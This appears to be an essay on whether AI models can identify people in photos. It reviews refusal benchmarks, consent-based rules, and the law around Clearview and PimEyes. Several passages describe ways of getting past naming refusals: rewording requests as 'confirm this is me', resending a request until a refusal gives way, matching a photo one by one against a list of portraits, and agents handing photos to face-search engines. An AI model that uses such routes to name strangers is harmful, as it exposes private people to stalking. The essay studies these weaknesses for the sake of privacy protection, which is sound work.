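*MultiPriv* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine learning conference ICML, tests whether models can connect scattered information about one person. The researchers invented 40 people and made a written profile and ten images for each, such as a portrait, an identity card, a medical report or a travel record. The full test has 1,119 images and nine tasks, which range from spotting a name to building a profile. The researchers tested more than 50 models, 18 of them on the tasks that involve linking.

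In one linking task, the model must decide whether different images belong to the same person. In another, it must infer one fact about someone from another fact. In the longest task, a model might have to read a patient's name on a medical report, find the vehicle licence with the same name and then read the address on it. A model can do this without comparing faces, so the scores measure a mixture of face matching and naming from context. The people are invented, so no model can have learned their faces in training.

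The best open model, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, scored 0.87 out of 1 on the linking tasks overall. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.83, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.81 and GPT-5 scored only 0.46. But the scoring counts a refusal as a failure, and GPT-5 refused nearly half the questions. When it answered, it was right 91% of the time, slightly more often than the Qwen model, so its low score reflects its refusals. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored almost the same as GPT-5 but refused much less often, so most of its failures had other causes. A company that looked only at the scores could mistake a model that misidentifies people for one that protects them by refusing.

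The appendix breaks refusals down by task, but two of its columns appear to be swapped. As printed, GPT-5 refused 93% of the English questions about whether images show the same person and answered 58% of them correctly, which is impossible. With the columns switched back, the English results are as follows.

| Model | Refused to judge whether images show the same person | Judged correctly | Refused to infer one fact from another |
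|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 27% | 58% | 93% |
| GPT-4o | 12% | 71% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8% | 69% | 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5% | 83% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2% | 85% | 36% |

Claude's row is the most surprising, given Anthropic's ban on naming people in images. Claude Sonnet 4 almost never refused to judge whether images belonged to one person. Perhaps the documents in the pictures made the task look like a routine document check. Or Claude's training may have covered requests for a name but not comparisons. If the second explanation is right, the user who suspects that a dating profile belongs to a colleague would get an answer from Claude despite the ban.

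GPT-5's refusals also depended on how much reasoning it did before answering, which OpenAI lets developers choose. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5 refused 30% of linking questions at the low setting, 50% at medium and 68% at high. They conclude that more reasoning makes the model more careful about privacy. Claude's results hardly changed with the setting, so the pattern doesn't hold for every model. But a developer who turns down GPT-5's reasoning to save money would also get a model that identifies people more readily.

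Language also affected refusal rates. At the medium setting, GPT-5 refused 43% of questions in English and 56% in Chinese. At the low setting, it refused 35% in English and 24% in Chinese. A deliberate privacy policy seems unlikely to produce this reversal.

### Recognising someone from a labelled photo

A user who wants a model to recognise a friend can first supply a labelled photo. *MMPB* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this works with 23 models and 111 subjects, including people, animals, objects and fictional characters. It introduced each subject under a made-up name, through reference photos or a written description, and then asked about new pictures. Some questions asked only whether the subject appeared. Most of the people came from films, but the model never had to give anyone's real name, and a "yes" only connected one picture the user supplied with another.

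GPT-4o, two Claude models and one open model, InternVL2.5-78B, still avoided many questions about people. The model that did this most avoided 2,237 of 7,501 questions, or 30%, though the total also includes questions about what a person would like or dislike. The researchers counted only stock refusal phrases, which left out the many times Claude 3.7 Sonnet described the picture without answering the question, so the true figure for evasion is higher. Google's Gemini models didn't show this behaviour, which fits with Max Woolf's comparison, where they named public figures.

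Kim and colleagues attribute the evasions to safety training. The best evidence for this is that the commercial models did better than the open ones at recognising a particular animal (73% against 69%) but worse at recognising a particular person (69% against 74%). If the commercial models simply had trouble matching pictures, they should have done worse on the animals too. However, these percentages are averages that hide large differences between individual models, and they don't separate refusals from mistakes.

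The appendix also includes GPT-4o's explanation for declining, which refers to privacy. This isn't evidence about the cause, because a model asked for its reasons writes a plausible explanation, and it would probably write the same one whether the refusal came from its training, a separate filter or a failure to detect a match. To find the cause, researchers would have to change one thing at a time, for instance by testing the same model with and without the company's filters.

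Besides refusing, models made mistakes. In 72 of 92 combinations of model, conversation length and type of introduction, they were better at noticing that a subject was absent than that it was present. For a blind user with enrolled friends, failing to recognize a friend would therefore be a more common mistake than giving the friend's name to a stranger. The first mistake is safer, but it would make the feature frustrating to use.

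Six open models recognised subjects 73% of the time after seeing five reference photos, and 77% of the time after reading a one-sentence description. So a user who tells a model that Ana has short red hair and glasses may do about as well as one who uploads her picture, without sharing an image of her face. The result also suggests that these models rely more on hair and clothes than on the features that distinguish one face from another, and would easily mistake a stranger with the same haircut for the subject.

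### Names from context

The informal 2026 test of Claude Opus 4.6 described earlier shows that a model can refuse to recognise faces and still identify people by other means. Three of the five photos of public figures contained clues, such as a conference setting, another person's T-shirt or distinctive tattoos. Claude identified the person in all three, partly by using web search, but gave the name in its answer for only one. It showed no sign of having found a name for the two photos without such clues.

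The results suggest that Claude declines to recognise faces but will follow other clues, though the test can't confirm this because it had no control group. The two people in the photos without clues may have been harder for Claude to recognise. A better design would show the same person with and without the clue, so that only the context changed. The tester was also uncomfortable uploading strangers' photos, and so left out private people. That was a decent choice, but it means the test can't show whether Claude would use clues to name someone who isn't famous.

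Tattoos don't clearly belong to either category. They are part of the body, so recognising someone by a tattoo feels close to recognising a face, but the Illinois biometric law explicitly excludes descriptions of them. To stop its model from identifying strangers, a company would need a rule that covers tattoos, clothes and companions as well as faces, and that also applies to the model's search tool.

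Claude's contradictory explanations for refusing are another reason not to treat a model's account of itself as evidence. They can also mislead users. Someone who believes that Claude can't recognise faces may share photos more freely than someone who knows that it chooses not to.

### Refusals that depend on who is in the picture

A model that won't name people should at least describe them, especially for blind users. In *VISTA*, Liao, Deng and Ren (2026) showed six models pictures of people from five ethnic groups and asked the same ten questions about each person, collecting ten answers to every question. Four of the models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, refused at most 2.2% of the time for any group. The other two refused far more often, and most often for Asian people.

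| Group | Qwen2-VL | Phi-3.5-Vision |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | 50.8% | 64.7% |
| Hispanic | 41.4% | 60.5% |
| Middle Eastern | 37.5% | 49.1% |
| White | 36.6% | 58.3% |
| Black | 35.4% | 54.4% |

Some refusals were sensible, because four of the ten questions called for judging someone's character from a photo, which a model should be reluctant to do. But the gap between groups also appeared with plain questions about appearance and setting, which gave no reason for caution. The researchers used only ten AI-generated pictures per group, so a few odd images could have affected the rates, but the gap remained when they repeated the test with real photographs.

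Both models are small and old, and the other four show that the problem is avoidable. Liao and colleagues didn't ask any model to name a person, but their method would work well for testing a rule about naming people. If a model refused to name Asian strangers more often than Black strangers, the rule would protect Asian people better, and the overall refusal rate would not show the difference.

### Refusals that change when the user asks again

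In *Physiognomy Revisited* (October 2026), Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh examined whether refusals are consistent. They asked image generators from OpenAI and Google to alter AI-generated faces to make the person look gay or straight and belong to a particular ethnic group. They sent each request up to five times, unchanged.

Google's model almost never refused, and it was consistent. OpenAI's model sometimes refused a request and then carried it out on another attempt. After five tries, between 17% and 30% of requests to OpenAI's model still hadn't produced an image, depending on where the faces came from. These figures exclude refusals followed by a successful retry, so a user who asked only once would have been refused more often. The model refused requests containing the word "gay" more often than those containing "straight", and refused more often for Asian and Hispanic identities than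 for Black and white ones.

When Datta and colleagues asked the same companies' models whether the person in a single photo was gay or straight, the models consistently declined, usually explaining that a photo can't show this. The image generators, however, often drew faces as if sexual orientation were visible in them, so a rule that covers one way of asking evidently doesn't automatically cover another.

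This study didn't test naming either, but unstable refusals would be a serious weakness in a rule on names, because a stranger's name only has to come out once. OpenAI reported a 98% refusal rate for GPT-4o when users asked it to identify a voice. Suppose a model refuses to name people from photos at the same rate, and each attempt is independent of the last. A user who asks five times then gets an answer with probability

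1 − 0.98^5 ≈ 0.096,

or almost 10%. After 35 attempts, the chance is about even. Attempts with the same photo are unlikely to be fully independent, so most strangers would be safer than this and a few would be much less safe. Companies could find out by sending each test photo many times and reporting how many people the model named at least once. That number would be more useful than the share of individual requests refused.

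### What none of these studies measured

Some of the studies measure how well models compare two faces, which matters for verifying a consenting user. Others measure how often models refuse to link or describe people, which has some bearing on identifying other people. None varied whether the person in the picture had consented or whether that person was the user, so the studies don't show whether any model treats a consenting user differently from a third party, which is the distinction the consent rule depends on.

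In 27% of cases, GPT-5 refused to judge whether images showed the same person. The people in those images were invented, and none of them had consented or was the user. If the user had written "both of these are me", GPT-5 might have refused less often, or it might have ignored the remark. A model that always answers or always refuses would look perfectly consistent in such a test but would fail the consent rule.

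Researchers could test this with a hundred volunteers who aren't famous, each of whom would provide a selfie, an older photo and written permission. They would send the same pictures to a model many times, saying that they show the user, a friend or a stranger. The model should help in the first case and refuse in the last. This would also avoid the problem that troubled the person who tested Claude, since everyone in the photos would have agreed to take part.

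The studies don't cover the strongest commercial models of late 2026 either. Newer models probably compare faces better than the ones tested, and any update can change how a model refuses. Researchers would have to repeat a test with volunteers for each new release. Even then, the test would only measure how a model responds to a statement about consent. The model would have no way to check which statements were true, although the researchers would know.

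## Whether a model can act on consent

Outside an experiment, a model receives an image and whatever the user types, without signed permission forms. To follow the consent rule, it would have to work out from the image and text whose face is shown and what that person has agreed to.

### What the model would have to know

A more exact form of the consent rule settles two kinds of case that the short form left open: comparing two photos of a colleague and recognising people who have enrolled.

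1. A model may confirm or deny that a face belongs to a particular person only if the person pictured, who is usually the user, has agreed to that comparison.
2. A model may name someone only if they have agreed to be recognised by that user.
3. Otherwise the model refuses, and it responds to right and wrong guesses in the same way.

Under this version, reading out a printed caption or a name badge doesn't count as naming, but searching the web for a stranger does. The model would refuse to check the colleague on the dating site but could greet climbing gym members who had opted in.

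A model can usually tell from the wording of a request whether the user wants to confirm an identity or get a name, but not whose face is in the picture. To check that the face is the user's, the model would need to compare it with a trusted picture of the user, which is itself a verification. Checking a third party's consent is close to circular, because the system has to scan the person's face to learn whether they have agreed to it, as Meta's glasses would have had to do.

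### A claim that costs nothing

In practice the model would have to rely on the user's word, and anyone can claim to be the person in a photo. Most people who upload a selfie are honest, but whether it is reasonable to believe them depends on what they ask for.

Suppose a chatbot receives 10,000 photos that show the user and 100 that show a stranger. (All the numbers in this example are illustrative.) Honest users know their own names, so only 10 of the 10,000 ask for it, perhaps to see what other people could find out. Users with a stranger's photo often want exactly that, and 90 of the 100 ask. The share of these requests that concern strangers is

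90 / (90 + 10) = 90%.

About 99% of the photos show the user, but nine in ten requests for a name are about somebody else. Even if users asked for a name with only 10 of the 100 photos of other people, half of the requests would be about strangers. Wrongly refusing also does less harm than wrongly naming a stranger, since an honest user who doesn't get their own name has lost nothing. A model should therefore refuse "this is me, what's my name?" almost regardless of the exact figures.

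If a model refuses to name people in photos but grants requests to "confirm that this is me", people with strangers' photos have a reason to rephrase their requests. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 honest users want a selfie checked against a passport, and 5 of the 100 others try the same with a stranger's picture. Strangers' photos then account for 5 of 505 checks, or 1%. If 80 of the 90 people who had asked for a stranger's name request a check instead, the share rises to 85 of 585, or about 15%.

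A claim is evidence only if people make it more often when it is true:

odds that the photo shows the user, given the claim = odds before the claim × P(claim | own photo) / P(claim | stranger's photo)

Once users learn that "this is me" gets them an answer, people asking about themselves and people asking about someone else both type it every time. The model then can't use the claim to tell them apart.

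The face search engine PimEyes has relied on this kind of promise for years. A user uploads a face and gets back similar faces from around the web, with links. According to Biometric Update's *PimEyes owner insists on 'ethical use' of facial recognition search site*, its owner, Giorgi Gobronidze, says people should search only for themselves or for people who have consented, which is nearly the consent rule. CNN's *Anyone can use this powerful facial-recognition tool* found nothing on the site to enforce this. Several Twitter users claimed to have identified US Capitol rioters with PimEyes, and the company told CNN that it couldn't prevent such searches because it can't verify who is searching. In a letter to Gobronidze, the US senator Marsha Blackburn (2025) quoted the promise that users "agree to self-search only" and asked how PimEyes checks it.

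Koever (2026), in *Ein Verbot, das niemand durchsetzt*, reports that German users can buy a monthly subscription from the company for €32.90 that covers up to 75 faces a day. Few people need to search for themselves that often, so the company's prices don't suggest that it expects only self-searches.

### From yes-or-no checks to a search

Suppose a man photographs a woman at a sports club and has the names and portraits of its 200 members. He can find her name without asking the model for it, by asking whether his photo matches the first portrait, then the second, and so on. This takes at most 200 questions, and about 100 on average if the order is random. If the model accepts several portraits at once, he can halve the list with each question and needs at most eight.

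The accuracy that makes a model fit to verify its users also makes it better at this kind of search for anyone with a list. With a false match rate of 1 in 10, about 20 of the other 199 members would also match, and he would still have to guess. At the rate of 1 in 10,000 that NIST requires for verification, the chance of even one false match among them is about 2%.

A user can also present a search as verification. FaceCheck.ID's *Reverse Image Search*, the homepage of a rival to PimEyes, invites people to upload a photo and "verify you are talking to the person they claim to be". The user may have a good reason, such as doubts about a dating match who has started asking for money. The match has claimed an identity, as in ordinary verification, but the software compares the match's face with a huge index, and neither the match nor the people in the index have agreed to this. So the word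 "verify" in a request is poor evidence that the user wants only a one-to-one check.

### Making consent checkable

The simplest remedy is to limit the number of checks. At five a day, the man at the sports club would need 40 days to get through his list, or four days if he opened ten accounts. The company could instead limit checks per face, but it would then have to recognise the woman's face each time he uploaded it, which means storing a face template of someone who never agreed to one. It could look for repeated copies of the same file without analysing faces, but he could avoid detection by cropping the picture. Limits on attempts slow a search and make it easier to notice, but they don't show whether anybody consented.

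Live capture comes closer to verifying consent. If the app has to take one of the two pictures at that moment, a match can only link the other picture to whoever is in front of the camera. The man can no longer use his photo of the woman, but someone can still check whether an old school picture shows them. An attacker might feed the app a synthetic video, though this takes some skill. The more basic problem is that a person can be in front of the camera without agreeing to it, since a violent partner or a border officer can hold a phone up to their face.

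Enrolment is the strongest protection against repeated checks. The user registers once, and the system then compares new pictures only with the account holder. Checking 200 names would require 200 accounts, each registered by a different member. Enrolment is also the only one of these remedies that can record a third party's consent. As with the glasses, a friend could opt in from her own account for one user, perhaps with an expiry date and a button to withdraw. Enrolment doesn't solve the problems of pressured consent or the scanning of bystanders. A friend who is happy to be named in holiday albums also may not want the assistant to name her in a photo somebody took outside a divorce lawyer's office.

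A separate verifier, like the one OpenAI and Anthropic use for account checks, makes the comparison instead of the chat model. But its result covers only the user, so it can't show whether the other people in an uploaded photo consent.

In all of these designs except the limits, the consent rule works because software outside the model collects evidence that the model couldn't get from a conversation. The model only looks up a record. If there is no record, as for nearly every stranger, it refuses, whatever the user types about permission.

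### Views that don't rest on consent

Even good records of consent would not satisfy Selinger and Hartzog (2019), who argue in *The Inconsentability of Facial Surveillance* that nobody can validly consent to face surveillance. They build on legal scholar Nancy Kim's work on what people can consent to. Part of their argument is that the risks are too opaque for individuals to judge. Someone who enrols today doesn't know who will own the company in ten years, or what it will compare the template with.

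The other part would hold even if everyone understood the risks. Selinger and Hartzog argue that individual decisions don't protect people's collective interest in obscurity, which roughly means that strangers can't easily recognise or find them. If most people in a town enrolled, for instance, shops would have a reason to install cameras, and those cameras would also scan the people who had said no.

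Hartzog and Selinger (2019), in *Why You Can't Really Consent to Facebook's Facial Recognition*, gave the company some credit for asking users about its face recognition settings but thought the offer too tainted for real agreement. *Privacy Nicks* (2024) extends the worry to uses that look harmless, counting unlocking phones and boarding flights by face among the small steps that accustom a society to being watched. Hartzog, in *Normalizing Facial Recognition Technology and The End of Obscurity*, concludes that a ban is the only appropriate response. An AI company that accepted this would have its model refuse to verify consenting users as well as to identify other people.

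A defender of consent can reply that the risks depend on the design. A template that stays on the user's phone, serves one purpose and is deleted on request is not much harder to understand than a house key. Selinger and Hartzog say that valid consent is impossible only for surveillance, and that for verification there is good reason to be sceptical. The defender can also accept that there is a collective interest and let legislatures ban whole systems, while still requiring consent for whatever remains legal. The evidence on habituation is mixed. Unlocking a phone by face was already routine when Facebook closed its tagging system amid public concern and when the EU banned untargeted scraping, though Meta has since gone back to matching faces. Selinger and Hartzog's case seems strong against large databases but fairly weak against a single check that the user asked for.

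Under the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which OpenAI's Model Spec now uses, a flow of information is appropriate if it matches what people expect in that setting. A flow has five elements: the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the terms on which it is shared. Consent is only one possible set of terms. A nurse's patients read her name on her badge without asking permission. If a stranger on a train gets her name from a chatbot, the recipient and the terms have changed, so the flow is wrong.

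The theory also explains why "it was already public" is a weak defence. *Dear Chatbots* (Sherman, 2026) compares an address in a paper file that someone has to visit a government office to see with the same address for sale online for a few dollars. Courts differ on how much it matters that information was already public. Hamilton (2026), writing for the Seventh Circuit in *In re: Clearview AI*, called one claim against the face search company Clearview speculative and noted that nobody accused it of more than scraping and analysing photos that were already public. According to the magazine *Canadian Lawyer*, a British Columbia ruling against the same company considered why people had originally posted their pictures. That approach is closer to Nissenbaum's test.

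Defenders of consent can answer that a setting's expectations are the majority's, and the person in the photo may want something else. In a small town, everyone may expect to hear who was seen at the gay bar, but the man who was there needs a veto whatever his neighbours expect. Nissenbaum's theory can account for this, because it also allows criticism of customs that serve bad ends. But a chatbot would then have to judge a town's customs from a cropped photo. Users can also invent a setting as easily as they can invent permission, by typing "I took this at a conference".

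On a third view, only the harm a request is likely to do matters. The general instruction about serious harm in Anthropic's system prompt comes close to this view. Suppose 1,000 people ask for the names of strangers, of whom 995 are curious and 5 are stalkers. The model should refuse if helping one stalker does more harm than satisfying 199 curious people does good, which it surely does. Naming a minister at a podium does more good than harm, so the model doesn't need to know whether the minister agreed.

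The best reply is that the model lacks the facts it needs. The woman on the train may have changed towns to escape someone, and she is probably the only person in the carriage who knows. Requiring her consent leaves the decision to her. A defender of consent can add that naming her against her will wrongs her even if no harm follows. A model that judges by harm could allow for the missing facts by refusing whenever it is unsure, and it would then treat private people much as the consent rule does. That wouldn't answer the second point, which conflicts with the idea that only harm counts.

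### Four hard cases

A complete ban would refuse all four of the requests below. The other approaches disagree.

| Request | Consent rule | What the setting expects | Likely harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this my missing child? | Refuse, unless a parent can agree for the child | Police do the matching | Depends on who is asking |
| Who is this soldier shooting prisoners? | Refuse | An investigator or court gets the name | High if the name is wrong |
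| Who is this man who keeps following me? | Refuse | Police or a court get the name | Depends on who is asking |
| Which of my friends are in this photo? | Refuse for anyone who hasn't agreed | Help | Low |

A father looking for his missing nine-year-old daughter uploads a picture of her and another of a girl in a shopping centre, and asks whether they are the same child. His daughter can't give meaningful consent, but a parent can often give it for her, and the Illinois law accepts a release from a legally authorised representative. The model can't tell whether he has custody or whether the girl's mother fled from him. PimEyes has dealt with this risk by banning all searches for minors, as Kashmir Hill reported in the New York Times. That ban would stop this father as well as a predator.

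Police can check custody before they search. Clearview AI's *Long Island Missing Child Rescue Operation Results in Successful Location* (2026) announces that an operation involving the company located 34 missing children and teenagers. That figure comes from a company promoting its product, and it covers the whole operation, so it doesn't show how many were found through face search. Kimery's *Clearview AI operational at BIA months before new facial recognition procurement* (2026) describes a US federal agency seeking six Clearview accounts for missing-person investigations. A chatbot can help the father write a description and contact the police, and leave the face comparison to them.

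Consent can also come after a person is identified but before anyone passes the information on. Police who find a missing adult generally ask before telling the family where the person is, because some missing adults left on purpose. A chatbot can't do this, because it gives its answer straight to the person who asked.

A war crimes investigator may want to identify a soldier filmed shooting prisoners. The soldier will never consent, and hardly anyone thinks he should have a veto, so requiring his consent gives the wrong result. Refusing the request may still be tolerable, because anyone can type "I am an investigator" as easily as "this is me". A wrong name could also put an innocent man and his family in danger. A company could handle this by checking organisations in advance, as OpenAI does for its security researchers, and requiring a second analyst to confirm any match. For everyone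 else, the model could still describe the uniform or work out where the video was filmed, though a unit badge and a date may narrow the suspects to a few dozen men.

People also disagree about who counts as an investigator. Blackburn's letter mentions a man who used image recognition software to identify US federal officers. She calls this doxxing (exposing someone's identity or private details online), while others would call it holding officials to account. A model that named people whenever the stated purpose was good enough would have to take a side.

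Refusing to identify a harasser can seriously harm an honest user. A user who asks for their own name already knows it, but a woman who has a photo of the man who follows her home may need his name to get a court order against him. He hasn't consented, and his wish to stay anonymous deserves little weight. But a stalker can upload a photo of his victim and tell the same story, and a model that acts on it gives him a name he can use to find her. In Illinois, the Cook County State's Attorney's *Data Privacy Alert* (2024) warns that people have already used the face search engine PimEyes for cyberstalking and doxxing.

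The model can't tell the two users apart, so it should probably refuse both and offer other help. It can help her keep a dated log, draft a police report, or write to the bar where he first approached her and ask it to preserve its camera footage. This is slower, and it depends on police who may not take her seriously. The refusal is defensible only because helping the wrong user could get someone killed.

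A user uploads a picture of eight friends at a lake, along with some labelled photos, and wants captions for an album. Suppose each friend has a 95% chance of being happy with this, independently of the others. The chance that all eight are happy with it is 0.95^8, or about 66%, so a strict consent rule would block something in about one such album in three. Leaving out only the name of a friend who objects doesn't protect her much, because anyone who knows the group can work out who the eighth person is.

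Most people would find a refusal silly here, because the user knows all eight names and the friends expect to appear in each other's albums. The easiest solution is for the user to type the names from left to right and let the model write the captions without comparing any faces. That isn't practical for an album of 2,000 pictures, but the friends could enrol instead. If they object, it would more likely be to the company holding their face templates than to the captions.

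### Clearview AI and PimEyes under the law

All of this assumes that a refusal prevents the user from learning the name. Two companies built their businesses on searching for faces without the consent of the people they index, and the law has restricted one much more than the other.

Clearview no longer sells to the public. In 2022 it settled a suit by the American Civil Liberties Union and accepted a permanent order not to give private parties access to its database except in compliance with the Illinois biometric law. Its customers are now US federal and state agencies and their contractors, according to Hamilton. A separate class action remains open. Its proposed settlement would have given the people in the database the value of a 23% stake in Clearview. In July 2026 the Seventh Circuit threw out its approval. Illinois residents would have received ten shares each and people in most other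 states one share, and nobody had represented the people receiving one share in the negotiations. The settlement wouldn't have required Clearview to stop scraping, and the judges didn't object to that.

IBTimes UK's *Palantir, Clearview AI, and 10 Other DHS Tech Firms Face Questions* (2026) reports that House Democrats are questioning 12 Department of Homeland Security contractors about personal data and safeguards.

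Abroad, Clearview has mostly argued that local law doesn't apply to it. The UK's data protection regulator fined the company more than £7.5 million in 2022, but a tribunal then ruled that the regulator had no jurisdiction. ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025) reports that a higher tribunal largely reversed that ruling, finding that Clearview's work relates to monitoring the behaviour of UK residents and that serving foreign police forces doesn't exempt it. The Court of Appeal heard Clearview's challenge from 19 to 21 October 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*), and no judgment seems to have followed by early December. The company denies that it monitors behaviour and says that an order to delete data could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*).

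In Canada, British Columbia's Court of Appeal rejected a similar argument in February 2026. The judges reasoned that accepting it would make any company that gathers personal information through a global search engine immune from domestic privacy law, according to The Canadian Press' *Clearview AI loses B.C. appeal of findings over facial recognition privacy breaches* (2026). In the EU, Greece has fined Clearview €20 million, on top of the Italian, French and Dutch fines, and ordered it to delete its data on people in Greece, as PPC Land's *Criminal charges filed against Clearview AI after regulatory fines fail* reports.

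Anyone can still use PimEyes. Its homepage, *Face Recognition Search Engine and Reverse Image Search*, advertises compliance with the GDPR. Hamburg's data protection authority disagrees, but after more than five years on a complaint from 2020 it did no more than send an information letter, on the grounds that the company is in Dubai and doesn't answer. *No action taken against PimEyes*, by the privacy organisation noyb, adds that the company gave addresses in Poland, the Seychelles and Belize during those years. The organisation is supporting a lawsuit to make the authority act, filed on 30 April 2026 according to kantorkel's *No tolerance for biometric mass surveillance* (2026).

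The AI Act's ban on untargeted scraping seems to fit PimEyes closely, but Germany didn't name the Bundesnetzagentur as the authority to enforce it until summer 2026. Koever reports that the agency has received one complaint about PimEyes and won't comment on whether it is investigating. In the United States, five Illinois residents filed a proposed class action against PimEyes in 2023, according to Biometric Update's *Amazon immune to BIPA this time biometric privacy suit filed against PimEyes*.

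PimEyes would have a consent problem even if all its users searched only for themselves, because it made templates of billions of other faces without asking anybody.

### What a refusal still achieves

Ordinary users can't get access to Clearview, but they can pay for PimEyes or FaceCheck.ID. Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that 1,000 people ask a chatbot to identify a stranger, and 50 of them pay for a face search when it refuses. If five of the 1,000 are stalkers and four of those pay, the refusal stops 949 curious people and one stalker. Measured by stalking alone, that is a modest result. If Selinger and Hartzog are right about obscurity, though, stopping the 949 also matters, because a world in which any bored passenger can learn your name for free is different from one in which it costs €32.90 and takes some effort.

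How well a refusal protects someone depends largely on what the model does next. In January 2026 Sherman asked four chatbots for someone's home address, and all of them declined. He then asked Gemini where else he could look, and it named several people-search sites that sell or publish addresses. ChatGPT at first described such services only in general terms, but listed ten by name when asked. Similarly, if a model refuses to name a woman but then recommends PimEyes, the user can still try to identify her there.

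Agents can remove even the extra step. FaceCheck.ID offers an interface that lets other software run searches, so an agent with web access could submit the photo, open the links and return a name without recognising anyone itself. Clearview is moving towards a similar combination by adding research to face search. *Clearview AI prototype points to next phase of facial recognition* (Kimery, 2026) describes a tool that could follow a face match with automated research into the person's background and associates. PimEyes returns only pictures and links, but an agent could go on to find the woman's employer and address in the same conversation. That is a good reason for AI companies to refuse even though face search engines already exist.

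If a company trains its model not to name people from their faces but lets its agents upload a private person's photo to a face search engine, the model's refusals mostly cover people it could not have named anyway.
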